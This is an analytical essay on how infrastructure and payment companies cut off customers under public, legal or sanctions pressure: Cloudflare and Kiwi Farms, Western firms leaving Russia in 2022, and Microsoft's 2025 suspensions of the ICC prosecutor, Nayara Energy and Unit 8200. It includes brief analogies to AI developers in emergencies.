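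On 5 August 2022 someone sent Canadian police a false report that Clara Sorrenti, a transgender activist and video streamer, had committed murders and planned more. Armed police went to her home. Vu and colleagues attribute the report to a Kiwi Farms member. As the harassment continued, Sorrenti started a campaign on 22 August to make Cloudflare drop the forum, and attackers flooded the site with junk traffic the next day. That week a caller who said he was a Kiwi Farms user also sent police to the home of Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman. Cloudflare was still not answering press enquiries on 25 August, according to Axios' *Campaign pushes Cloudflare to drop trans hate site* (2022).

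Cloudflare responded on Wednesday 31 August with a long policy article that did not mention Kiwi Farms. In it, Prince and Starzak distinguished hosting from security services. Cloudflare might remove content from sites it hosted if the content incited violence or disclosed sensitive personal information. Kiwi Farms would have had trouble meeting that standard, but Cloudflare provided it only with security services. For those, the company would act on sanctions, legal orders and content illegal in the United States, such as images of child abuse.

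The article compared Cloudflare to a telephone company that does not disconnect people for saying awful things, and to a fire department that responds regardless of a householder's character. The fire comparison fits a forum used to organise harassment less well than it fits a bad person's burning house, because protecting the forum also keeps the harassment going.

Prince and Starzak went further than Prince had in 2017 or 2019. They wrote that Cloudflare should have no power to end security services over content. They added that dropping two sites in the past did not mean the company had been right to do so or would ever do it again.

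### The reversal three days later

Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms on Saturday 3 September. In *Blocking Kiwifarms*, Prince wrote that specific threats on the site had escalated over the previous 48 hours into "an unprecedented emergency and immediate threat to human life". He said that Cloudflare had reported possible crimes and imminent threats to police in several jurisdictions over two weeks, and that the police were investigating but not fast enough to keep up with the growing danger. Cloudflare decided alone, he said, because infrastructure companies had no mechanism for working quickly with legal authorities in an emergency.

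The post announced a block already in force and mentioned no advance notice. Anyone who tried to reach the forum through Cloudflare saw a page explaining the decision. Prince warned that the forum would probably find another provider and that its users, feeling more isolated, might lash out, so the block might even have made the emergency worse.

He also denied that Cloudflare was acting "directly because of the pressure campaign". The timing gives this denial some support. The 48 hours he described began after the policy article appeared, so something could have changed between the two decisions. Vu and colleagues found that the campaign's tweets peaked on 25 August, at nearly 900 from about 600 users, and then declined. Cloudflare kept serving Kiwi Farms through that peak and defended its neutrality six days later. Alissa Starzak, its head of public policy, acknowledged the complaints but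 said that direct threats with specific details had prompted the block, according to Tech Newsday's *Cloudflare Explains why it Blocked Access to Kiwi Farms*.

There are also good reasons to doubt the denial. Cloudflare had been reporting imminent threats to the police for two weeks, so it already thought lives might be at risk when it published the policy article. Prince quoted none of the new threats. Techdirt's *Everyone’s Mad At Cloudflare; Is There Room For Principled Takes On Moderation?* found the 48-hour explanation hard to believe, given the forum's long history of targeted threats. Vu and colleagues wrote that the technology firms gave in to public pressure. Tweets measure only part of that pressure, which also included national headlines, a planned protest at Cloudflare's headquarters and a demand from Greene to take the site down.

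In Prince's account, the campaign was an indirect cause. He wrote that forum users felt attacked and became more aggressive, which created the emergency. The most likely explanation is that new threats prompted Cloudflare to act when it did, and that the campaign had made it watch this one forum, among millions of customers, closely enough to respond to them. Without seeing the threats, it is hard to tell whether Cloudflare would have done the same for a victim with no campaign behind her. A public outcry over a dangerous AI model would make its developer's motives similarly hard to judge, since the outcry and the danger would probably grow together.

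### Whether the neutrality rule constrained anything

Cloudflare never formally gave up neutrality. After blocking Kiwi Farms, Prince wrote that the 31 August policy still applied and that nobody should treat the block as a precedent. He now thought it would have been appropriate to wait for legal process before cutting off the Daily Stormer and 8chan. Cloudflare's accepted grounds for an exception had narrowed from its chief executive's anger to an imminent danger to life.

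But Cloudflare had not published any of the three grounds before it used them. A customer who relied on the policy article to predict Cloudflare's conduct would have been wrong within three days. None of the three decisions met Prince's own definition of due process, which requires rules that people can know beforehand. Prince could also suspend the rule himself, and in 2017 he did so in a morning.

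The rule probably did restrain Cloudflare outside such crises. The company had millions of customers and faced constant demands to drop some of them, yet it dropped only three sites for these reasons in about five years. It also kept serving Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, when many other companies left. Still, refusing most demands does a company little harm, because few people hear about them. The journalist Casey Newton, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, argued that neutrality even helped Cloudflare by sparing it difficult decisions and keeping it out of cultural disputes and away from regulators' attention.

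Cloudflare set its rule aside when public attention was highest and people had died or seemed about to. An AI developer's published commitments may likewise predict its conduct fairly well in ordinary times but rather badly in an AI emergency. A commitment would be more informative if it listed the permitted exceptions in advance and gave someone other than the chief executive a say in using them.

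Prince and Starzak's main argument against exceptions was that they invite more demands. They wrote that after both earlier terminations, Cloudflare saw a dramatic increase in authoritarian governments trying to have it drop human rights organisations, often by quoting its own justifications. They gave no figures and named no governments, and the claim helped them defend an unpopular policy. It is still plausible, because a company that has made one exception can no longer say it never makes any, and Prince had predicted the problem on the day he dropped the Daily Stormer.

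Exceptions may also weaken a company in court. Cloudflare regularly contests orders to restrict basic internet services worldwide, and Prince and Starzak wrote that each use of discretion undermined its argument in those cases. However, they reported no case in which Cloudflare gave in to a demand from one of these governments. The Washington Post's Will Oremus suggested to Newton that these three sites were extreme enough for a company to drop them without being drawn into dropping others. The small number of later exceptions fits that view, though it does not show how much effort Cloudflare spent refusing the extra demands.

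### What the cutoff did to Kiwi Farms

The best evidence on the results comes from Vu and colleagues, who had been copying Kiwi Farms for years. They had 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users, from 2013 to the end of 2022. They added 4.6 million posts from the forum's main rival (Lolcow Farm), about 525,000 Telegram messages, the campaign's tweets, and estimates of web traffic and searches.

The study compared daily activity on Kiwi Farms in the two months before Cloudflare's decision with the four months after it. About 95% of the time, a randomly chosen day after the decision had fewer posts than one before it. The later period includes weeks when the forum was completely down, so this figure reflects both outages and lasting losses. Activity on Lolcow Farm did not change significantly, so a general lull in such forums is unlikely to explain the drop.

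Cloudflare's withdrawal had a modest effect on Kiwi Farms. Posting fell by about 20% at once, but the forum stayed available at a Russian address protected by DDoS-Guard, which had also helped Parler. Global searches for the forum rose sevenfold as the news spread. Activity fell much further when DDoS-Guard also withdrew on 5 September. DiamWall, another protection firm, withdrew on 15 September, and the forum went silent for about a week. It returned on 27 September and ran for nearly a month, until Zayo, one of the roughly 15 carriers at the top of the internet's network hierarchy, blocked it. After another silent week, it came back on 30 October and stayed up, with brief interruptions.

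By the end of the year, posts, users and traffic had all fallen by about half. About 87% of casual users left, but roughly half of the most active 9% of users, who had written about 80% of the posts before the disruption, stayed. About 1,500 newcomers joined, and for two weeks their posts scored more than twice as high as usual for toxicity. Many users moved to Telegram while the forum was down but returned when it came back online.

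The campaigners lost interest within weeks, but the forum's owner kept working. He changed hosts, built his own defences against attacks and routed traffic around the carriers that refused it. Vu and colleagues concluded that such a campaign is unlikely to succeed unless someone arrests, deters or exhausts the person who runs the site. A neo-Nazi group in New Zealand also lost service in the cutoff because it used the same host as Kiwi Farms.

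These measurements don't show whether Cloudflare protected people from imminent violence, which was its stated purpose. Vu and colleagues had no data on offline harassment. A few days of disruption might have prevented an attack even though the forum recovered, or the block might have provoked more threats, as Prince feared.

They also doubted that a government could have done better through the courts. If a regulator needed a separate order for each supplier, and had to assess the effect of one before seeking the next, it would take months to do what the companies did in hours or days. Private suppliers can therefore be the only ones able to act in time, even when they say, as Cloudflare did, that someone else should decide.

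### The forum and Cloudflare's policy since 2022

In December 2022, Starzak's *Applying Human Rights Frameworks to our approach to abuse* tied Cloudflare's handling of complaints to its human rights commitments. The August article still seems to describe the basic policy. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and other online abuse, cited that article as the company's explanation of its approach when it criticised Cloudflare in July 2024 for protecting phishing sites and sellers of criminal services. Cloudflare prefers to pass most complaints to the site's owner or host.

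Kiwi Farms kept losing suppliers. In May 2023 Harica, a Greek organisation that issues security certificates, gave the forum three days to replace the certificates for its dark web site. But it postponed the decision a day later, after someone politely pointed out that only one other organisation issued such certificates. The forum operated mainly on the dark web from May to July 2023, then tried to return to the ordinary web using its own protection system, though service was unstable at first.

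Kiwi Farms was online again by 2025, when Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began enforcing a new online safety law. The site first blocked British users to stay outside the law's reach and later readmitted them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In August 2025, Kiwi Farms and the message board 4chan sued Ofcom in a US federal court. On 1 December, Ofcom asked the court to dismiss the case, according to a timeline by the law firm Katten.

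## Payment, software and network companies leave Russia in 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and within two weeks many Western technology companies had stopped some or all of their business in Russia. Amazon and Cloudflare had each cut off one website at a time, but these companies were deciding whether to withdraw services from a country of more than 140 million people, most of whom had no say in the war. Ukraine publicly demanded cutoffs, Western governments kept adding sanctions, and the companies that stayed became more conspicuous as others left.

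### What each company stopped

| Date in 2022 | Company | What it stopped, and for whom | Notice | Did sanctions require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Mastercard | Network access for several sanctioned banks | None announced | Yes |
| 28 February | Namecheap | Domain names and hosting for customers in Russia | About a week | No |
| 1 March | Apple | Sales of devices in Russia; it also limited Apple Pay but kept the App Store open | None | No, apart from payments through sanctioned banks |
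| 3 March | Google | Advertising sales in Russia, and a week later paid apps and subscriptions; Search, Gmail and YouTube stayed | None | No, though sanctions had disrupted payments |
| 4 March | Microsoft | New sales of products and services in Russia | None; existing customers largely kept service | Partly |
| 4 March | Cogent | Internet transit for Russian networks | About a day | No, though it cited sanctions |
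| 5 March | PayPal | Accounts in Russia; users could withdraw money for a time | None | No |
| 5 March | Visa and Mastercard | Payments across Russia's border | Several days | No |
| 8 March | Amazon Web Services | New accounts for customers in Russia and Belarus | None; existing customers kept service | No |
| 8 March | Lumen | Its remaining services inside Russia | None | No |

Apple, Microsoft and Amazon mainly stopped new sales in Russia. People there who already had an iPhone, a Windows licence or an AWS account could generally keep using it, so most of these steps were not service cutoffs. A sales stop is easier to reverse than a cutoff and does little harm to people who already depend on the product. The payment companies, the two network carriers and Namecheap went further and withdrew services that people were using.

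Namecheap, an American company that registers domain names, had much of its staff in Ukraine. It told its Russian customers that it was ending service because of the Russian regime's war crimes, and gave them a week, until 6 March, to move their domains. It also offered help to sites that opposed the Russian government. The notice was short but workable, because a domain owner can switch registrars fairly easily.

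### Blocking named banks and leaving a country

Sanctions on a bank make clear exactly whom a card network must cut off. The network can refuse that bank's cards and accept all others, because the first digits of a card number identify the issuing bank. On 28 February, Mastercard (2022) announced that it had blocked several financial institutions as a result of sanction orders. The sanctions compelled this cutoff, and customers of other Russian banks kept their service.

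Five days later, Mastercard suspended its network services throughout Russia. In its statement of 5 March, Mastercard (2022) wrote that regulators had required the earlier blocks but that it had "decided" on the suspension itself. Visa (2022), which announced its own suspension the same day, wrote that it was "compelled to act" by the invasion, but it cited no law and said it was responding in line with its values, so its suspension was also unilateral.

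The card networks' withdrawals also differ from the usual overcompliance, because the networks had just shown that they could block individual banks. Sanctions may still have made leaving easier. Mastercard wrote that its decision "flows from" the blocks it had already made. With major banks already excluded, it was also giving up less business than it would have two weeks earlier.

Sanctions can also cover a whole territory. Prince wrote in *Steps we've taken around Cloudflare's services in Ukraine, Belarus, and Russia* that the new sanctions applied to every resident of the breakaway regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. Cloudflare closed off paid access there. In Russia, it removed only the customers it had linked to sanctioned banks, influence campaigns and other listed parties.

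### Why Russian cards kept working at home

When someone pays by card, a central computer called a switch relays the approval request from the shop's bank to the bank that issued the card, then relays back the answer. A card network such as Visa runs the switch in most countries, but in Russia the central bank's National Payment Card System runs it for all domestic card payments.

Russia built this system in response to an earlier cutoff. In 2014 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several Russian banks to comply with American sanctions over Crimea. Russia then required domestic payments to go through its own switch and created a national card brand, Mir. Because this system was already in place, the 2022 cutoff had less effect.

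In March 2022, Russian customers could still use their Visa cards in a Moscow supermarket because a Russian payment system carried requests between Russian banks. The same cards did not work in Istanbul, because a Turkish shop's bank needed Visa to reach the Russian bank, and Visa no longer carried those requests. Foreign cards stopped working in Russia for the same reason. The two networks' earlier block on WikiLeaks had done more damage because WikiLeaks had no such system to fall back on.

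The announcements left unclear whether cards issued in Russia would still work inside the country. Mastercard said that its network would no longer support cards from Russian banks, inside or outside Russia. The Block's *Mastercard, Visa suspend services in Russia amid invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reported that both companies said cards issued in Russia would no longer work. Russia's central bank explained on the day of the announcement that the cards would keep working inside Russia, according to CoinDesk's *Visa, Mastercard Join PayPal in Suspending Russian Operations* (2022). The next day, Mastercard added a note to its statement saying that it would not be able to block domestic payments.

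A Visa spokesperson expected the cutoff to be complete within a week, according to The San Juan Daily Star. That gave Russians abroad a few days to withdraw cash. Thousands of Russian tourists were stuck in Thailand that month, with cancelled flights and cards that no longer worked. Russians who had left because they opposed the war could no longer use these cards to reach their savings, and people in Russia could no longer use them to pay for foreign websites or services. The Russian state's domestic revenue didn't depend on Visa or Mastercard.

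Both networks accepted a real loss by leaving, since each had told investors that Russia brought in about 4% of its revenue in 2021. Their departure was a much stronger test of a supplier's willingness to act than Amazon's suspension of Parler, a small customer. But neither network risked its survival, and sanctions would have taken part of the revenue anyway.

### Requests from Kyiv, and companies following one another

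Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister and minister for digital transformation, wrote to dozens of companies and published many of the letters on Twitter. On 25 February he asked Apple to stop supplying devices to Russia and to block the App Store there. Apple stopped selling devices in Russia within days but left the App Store open. Fedorov also wrote to payment companies, cloud providers and cryptocurrency exchanges, and asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite service in Ukraine.

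President Volodymyr Zelensky asked American lawmakers on 5 March to support suspending Visa and Mastercard in Russia. The two companies announced later that day that they would suspend operations there, and President Joe Biden "welcomed the decision", according to The Moscow Times' *Visa, Mastercard Suspend Operations in Russia* (2022). The Business Standard's *Visa, Mastercard suspend operations in Russia over Ukraine invasion* reported that Biden did so in a call with Zelensky.

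Ukraine's requests were an unusual form of informal government pressure, because Ukraine had no regulatory power over most of these companies and relied on public sympathy instead. The requests were not enough on their own, since several companies refused them. CoinDesk listed eight cryptocurrency exchanges that Ukraine had asked to block all Russian accounts. Coinbase and Binance, two of the largest, declined. The chief executive of Kraken, which had received no request, said the exchange would act if the law required it.

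Mastercard also said it had heard from employees, as well as customers, shareholders and governments. The list doesn't show which group mattered most. Some evidence suggests that reputation mattered. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Navigating market exits* found the highest rates of announced withdrawal in industries sensitive to consumers, such as entertainment, tourism and advertising. Only about 10% of companies in defence and in marine transport left, while two-thirds stayed in both energy and metals and mining. These industries also differ in how easily a company can leave, since a mine is harder to leave than an advertising account.

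The payment companies left in quick succession. TransferGo, a money transfer firm, had already withdrawn when the app-based bank Revolut announced its exit on Friday 4 March, according to The Block. PayPal followed on Saturday, and Visa and Mastercard a few hours later. Like Parler's suppliers, the companies could have acted this close together without any agreement between them.

The exit of Lumen, one of the largest internet carriers, is better evidence of imitation. Cogent had cut off its Russian customers on Friday. On Monday Lumen said only that it would take no new business in Russia and had ended one contract with a Russian financial institution. On Tuesday it announced that it was leaving Russia completely (Euronews, 2022). Lumen cited a growing security risk and possible action by the Russian state, but acknowledged that it had seen no disruption to its network. It may have received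 new information about that risk overnight, but fear of being the large American carrier that stayed would explain the change equally well.

An AI developer in an emergency would probably face similar pressure if a rival withdrew a comparable model first. The Russian exits suggest that it could then decide to do the same within hours or days, even without new evidence that its own model was dangerous.

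### ICANN and Cloudflare refuse

On 28 February ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, received Fedorov's most drastic request. OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022) reproduced the letter and ICANN's reply. Fedorov asked ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains, including .ru, and to help revoke the security certificates of sites that used them. He also asked it to shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg, which help computers find the right part of the domain name system. He argued that Russian websites were spreading the propaganda that made the war possible.

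ICANN refused on 2 March. It replied that it did not issue or control the certificates and that independent operators ran the root servers. It therefore could not have met every demand. On the domains, ICANN said that its policies did not let it disconnect one at another country's request. It normally acts on requests from authorised parties within the country concerned. Its refusal on .ru rested on rules and principle as well as on technical limits.

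ICANN also argued that Fedorov's plan would defeat his aim of helping people find reliable information, because they need broad internet access to find it. Andrew Sullivan, the president of the Internet Society, made a similar argument. Disconnecting a whole population would stop disinformation coming from there, he wrote, but "it also stops the flow of truth".

Removing .ru would have broken the addresses of opposition sites, hospitals and shops as well as state media. The Russian authorities could have told Russian networks to use a substitute directory, which would have restored many sites for Russians but not for people abroad. Control of that directory would have given the state more control over what Russians could see.

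Fedorov also demanded that Cloudflare stop serving Russian sites and block Russians from its services, according to Computing's *Cloudflare co-launches project to protect critical infrustructure*. Prince replied on 7 March that Russia needed "more Internet access, not less". He wrote that Cloudflare had consulted government and civil society experts about the calls to leave Russia, and that it had seen a dramatic rise in requests from Russian networks to foreign media, which he took to mean that ordinary Russians wanted outside news.

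He argued that a full withdrawal would do little harm to the Russian government, which had threatened to block some Cloudflare services and would probably celebrate if they disappeared. He said it would also expose critics of the government who used Cloudflare to protect their sites from attack. Cloudflare did move its customers' encryption keys out of Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, and it set its servers there to disable themselves if they lost power or their internet connection. These precautions addressed the kind of security risk that Lumen gave as its reason for leaving.

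Critics replied that Cloudflare was also protecting the Russian side. TechCentral reported that Pravda.ru, a pro-Kremlin news site, used Cloudflare's protection, and quoted the head of a security company who wanted Russia to have no such protection "in any way, shape or form". Prince's argument about access to foreign news doesn't justify protecting Pravda.ru. But dropping the site would have required Cloudflare to judge a customer's content, which it had tried to avoid since 2017.

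Akamai chose which customers to drop without judging what they published. It kept its network in Russia running, stopped selling there, and ended its business with companies majority-owned by the Russian state. Ownership is a cruder test than conduct, and private companies can also serve the state. But ownership is fairly easy to check, and most ordinary users kept their service.

### Russia's connections after Cogent and Lumen left

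Cogent served several of Russia's largest telecom companies. On 3 March, it sent them a letter saying it would end service at 5 p.m. GMT the next day because sanctions and the security situation made it "impossible" to continue. Cogent said it would also take back the internet addresses it had supplied and switch off any customer equipment in its buildings. *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia* (Madory, 2022) reproduces the letter.

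VEON, a mobile operator, and Transtelecom lost their Cogent connections five minutes after the deadline. But Rostelecom, the state-controlled carrier, and Megafon, another mobile operator, were still using Cogent on 7 March. ThousandEyes' *Russia and the Global Internet* (2022) compared routing records from 8 February and 8 March and found that Cogent's links to Rostelecom appeared over 140% more often in the later records. At least at first, the state-controlled carrier kept a connection that some of its competitors had lost.

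Lumen disconnected its equipment inside Russia but said that it still served internet providers elsewhere that routed traffic into the country. Madory described Lumen as Russia's top international transit provider, while the company called its Russian business "extremely small and very limited". Both descriptions can be right, because Russian networks can connect to a foreign carrier in Frankfurt or Stockholm.

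Campbell and Gahnberg (2022) warned in *How Refusing Russian Networks Will Impact the Internet* that losing Cogent could have a significant effect because its customers were so large. Later measurements showed a small effect. In *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?*, Aben (2022) counted direct links between Russian networks and three of the largest carriers from 1 February to 19 March. Cogent lost eight links and gained none, and Lumen lost seven and gained two. Aben mentions no announced withdrawal by Arelion, but it lost 13 and gained six. Some of the losses may therefore reflect ordinary changes or Russian networks' own decisions.

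The London Internet Exchange, where networks meet to swap traffic, also disconnected Rostelecom and Megafon. Aben tracked routes that had passed through Megafon's connection there. On 11 March about three-quarters of them shifted to other Russian carriers within hours, and the destinations stayed reachable. Some routes moved to exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt. *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (Trusin, Bertholdo and Santanna, 2022) reports that the two companies had little traffic in London and had already been planning to leave.

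Trusin and colleagues examined routing records from five exchanges on four continents between 19 February and 29 April. On average, about 11% of the Russian networks visible at each exchange before the war had disappeared by the end, but new ones had joined and the total had grown. The average loss of Ukrainian networks was almost the same, largely because of power cuts, physical damage and cyberattacks. In a preliminary analysis, *Internet Performance in the 2022 Conflict in Ukraine* (Mizrahi, 2022) found that performance had improved in Russia and worsened in Ukraine.

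Two carriers could not completely disconnect Russia while others stayed, but these results don't show that a complete disconnection would have been harmless. Aben also saw delays on Rostelecom and Transtelecom rise and fall daily, a pattern typical of congestion. He noted that carriers usually sell transit by the year, so some connections might end later. The Russian government's own blocking also affected what Russians could reach, and Prince said this blocking was increasing. ThousandEyes found that several Russian institutions had blocked foreign visitors from their websites.

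Cogent's cutoff also reduced capacity for people in Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, who had nothing to do with the invasion, because VEON and Transtelecom carried traffic for those countries. Kazakhstan's main provider began to show the same signs of congestion as the Russian carriers.

### The exemption for communications, six weeks after the invasion

On 7 April the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued *General License No. 25* (2022). A general licence permits a whole class of transactions without individual applications. This one authorised dealings needed for telecommunications with Russia that US sanctions would otherwise prohibit. It also covered services, software and equipment for communicating over the internet, including email, messaging, video calls, social networks, web hosting and domain registration. It did not lift export controls or permit most dealings with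 Russia's central bank.

Access Now and other digital rights groups had urged Washington not to disrupt Russia's internet, because it could be activists' only access to the outside world, according to Tech Newsday's *U.S. Exempt Internet Services From Russian Sanctions* (2022). A CircleID commentary (2022) had warned in early March that infrastructure companies' overcompliance with sanctions could have devastating effects, and cited years of blocked or degraded services in Iran, Cuba and Syria.

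The licence came 42 days after the invasion and about a month after the main exits, so companies had to decide what to do in Russia without it. The US government had shown it could act faster. When Biden imposed sanctions on Donetsk and Luhansk on 21 February, the Treasury issued an exemption for internet communications, OFAC's *General License No. 22*, along with the order.

A carrier in early March therefore had some reason for caution. Sanctions did not require it to disconnect every Russian network, but a Russian customer might pay through a listed bank or have a listed owner. Part of what looks like overcompliance was a response to rules that the government had not yet clarified. But the licence alone could not bring back companies that had left for other reasons. Lumen, which cited security, still described its network in Russia as disconnected in a statement with details as of 1 May.

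Later versions of the exemption were more precise. OFAC's *Are transactions related to telecommunications and certain internet-based communications* (2022) explains that version 25G, in place by October 2024, withholds the exemption from named organisations, including the state broadcasters Channel One and Russia-1. This lets the government single out propaganda outlets while protecting general communications. But companies need such a list when sanctions begin, since in 2022 they had made their decisions by April. Exemptions from an order to restrict an AI model would likewise do little for hospitals or security researchers if they arrived weeks after the developer had shut everyone out.

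### Announced exits and completed ones

Companies often took longer to leave Russia than to announce that they would. A team at Yale began publishing a list of company responses within days of the invasion, and by March 2023 it had counted over 1,000 companies that had curtailed operations in Russia. But *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia* (Evenett and Pisani, 2023) found that only 8.5% of companies from the European Union and G7 countries had disposed of at least one Russian subsidiary by the end of November 2022.

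Evenett and Pisani started from 1,404 companies that owned 2,405 subsidiaries in Russia and could confirm a divestment by 120 of the companies (University of St. Gallen, 2023). The peer-reviewed version, *Geopolitics, conflict, and decoupling* (Evenett and Pisani, 2023), put the share of companies that divested at 5% to 13%, depending on the method.

Yale's researchers accused Evenett and Pisani of using fabricated data, and the Swiss pair sent letters from a lawyer, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies* (2023). Much of the gap between the two teams' findings came from their definitions. Yale followed mostly well-known multinationals with revenue of at least $100 million, included companies that only traded or licensed products in Russia, and graded their responses from A to F. Evenett and Pisani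 included only companies with a Russian subsidiary, set the revenue threshold at $1 million, and counted an exit only once the company had completed its divestment.

Yale's team also objected that the Swiss list included Russian oligarchs and companies generally regarded as Russian, such as Yandex. If so, the true exit rate among Western companies would be somewhat higher. But Yale's headline figure includes companies that only cut back, so it doesn't measure how many left.

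Neither measure quite fits service cutoffs. Visa ended its cross-border service in 2022 but still owns a Russian subsidiary. CNews (2026) reported that the subsidiary had almost no revenue in 2025 and lost 572 million roubles. Under Evenett and Pisani's test, Visa would count as a company that stayed, although Russians abroad lost its service within days. Their result is good evidence that companies are slow to give up property, but much weaker evidence that they fail to carry out announced cutoffs. The Cogent case raises more doubt about whether companies carry out cutoffs, because Cogent's largest customer was still connected days after the deadline.

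Selling became harder as Russia tightened its conditions, so companies that delayed had much less choice. The consultancy Kept counted 202 exit deals in 2022, 111 in 2023, 63 in 2024 and 23 in 2025, according to Russia.Post.

### Russia's foreign companies and cards in 2026

Kyiv School of Economics' *565 international companies have fully exited Russia* (2026) counted 2,362 foreign companies still in Russia in July, more than four years after the invasion. They made up 55% of the companies in its database. Another 1,373 had suspended operations or announced plans to leave, and 565, about 13%, had left completely. Citigroup and Airbus were among the 18 that finished leaving in the first half of the year.

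Old Visa and Mastercard cards also still work inside Russia because the national card system treats them like Mir cards, the central bank said in November, according to Moskva 24 (2026). The news agency Prime (2026) reported that the number of these cards was down by a quarter at the end of June. The central bank has set no date for withdrawing them, according to the newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Russian banks still earn fees on the cards, and the business news outlet RBC (2026) reported in December that the national card system had postponed a cut in those fees by a year.

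## Microsoft in 2025: a court prosecutor, an Indian refiner and an Israeli army unit

When Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia in 2022, it left most existing customers connected. In 2025 an international prosecutor, an Indian oil company and an Israeli army unit all lost Microsoft services they were already using. The pressure came from American sanctions in the prosecutor's case, from European sanctions in the oil company's, and from journalists and Microsoft's own employees in the army unit's. Because the supplier was the same in all three cases, it is easier to see how the source of pressure affects a cutoff, although the customers were also very different.

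### The prosecutor's email account

On 6 February 2025 President Donald Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a few months earlier. Trump's order barred American companies from providing services to Khan. It did not yet cover the court, which was Microsoft's customer and supplied Khan's account.

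Citing court staff, Quell (2025) reported for the Associated Press on 15 May, in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address. Khan had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft did not respond to the AP before publication. It later told Danish media in a statement that it had been in touch with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the official being disconnected, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the denial to reporters in June, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

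This denial covered the court as a whole, so it is compatible with the original report, which was about one man's account. Satariano and Smialek (2025) wrote in The New York Times that Microsoft had suspended the account, and that the company said it made this decision in consultation with the court. Microsoft added that it had since changed its policies.

In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, gave British MPs a different account. He said that terminating Khan's access was the ICC's decision and "not Microsoft's", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When an MP objected that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions, Milward replied "We did", but added that the court can switch its own users on and off. Microsoft then apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks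 UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company again said that it had been in contact with the court throughout and had never suspended the court's service.

Everyone agrees that Khan lost the account because of the sanctions, but it is still unclear who made the decision and who carried it out. Even if an administrator at the court closed the account, the court had little choice, because Microsoft could not lawfully keep serving Khan. The cutoff was therefore compelled, and it was also precise.

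### Nayara Energy and European law

On 18 July 2025 the European Union added Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, to its sanctions against Russia. It did so mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of Nayara, according to WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls and sanctions. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of its fuel stations, according to S&P Global.

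Within ten days Microsoft had suspended Nayara's services. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reported that Microsoft gave no warning. Employees lost access to Outlook and Teams, and Nayara turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, as a stopgap, according to the same article. Nayara also lost access to its data in Microsoft's cloud. It complained that it had fully paid for its licences, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

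Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the cutoff. Although EU sanctions do not generally bind companies outside the EU, they bind companies incorporated there and anyone doing business even partly on EU territory. Microsoft has subsidiaries, staff and data centres in Europe. If any of them helped serve Nayara, for example by storing its files or issuing its licences, Microsoft risked breaking the ban on making economic resources available to a listed company. Microsoft did not answer WorldECR's emails, so this explanation is an inference. Because a global cloud service runs on shared systems, a supplier may find it hard to prove quickly that no European office is involved, which encourages it to overcomply.

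Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court under an Indian law that lets courts grant temporary relief while a contract dispute goes to arbitration. It said Microsoft had acted solely on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). The court issued notice of the case on 28 July. Microsoft restored service two days later, before the scheduled hearing, and the court closed the case, leaving Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Nayara called this a decision in its favour, but the court did not rule on whether European law required the suspension.

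The EU had not lifted its sanctions in the meantime. Nayara was still running its refinery at a reduced rate because it lacked storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Microsoft said only that it was in discussions with the EU, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. It may have concluded that the sanctions did not apply, found a way to serve Nayara without its European operations, or decided to risk a European penalty. In the first two cases, a few days of checking beforehand could have spared Nayara the outage.

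### Unit 8200 and the outside review

Before Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, it had already investigated its work for the Israeli military once. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. But Microsoft acknowledged it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

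According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on 6 August that Unit 8200 was storing vast quantities of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August the company announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. The National (2025) reported that No Azure for Apartheid, an employee campaign, dismissed the review as another delaying tactic.

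Smith announced the result to employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions and their storage and AI services. The company continued its cybersecurity work in Israel, and the review stayed open.

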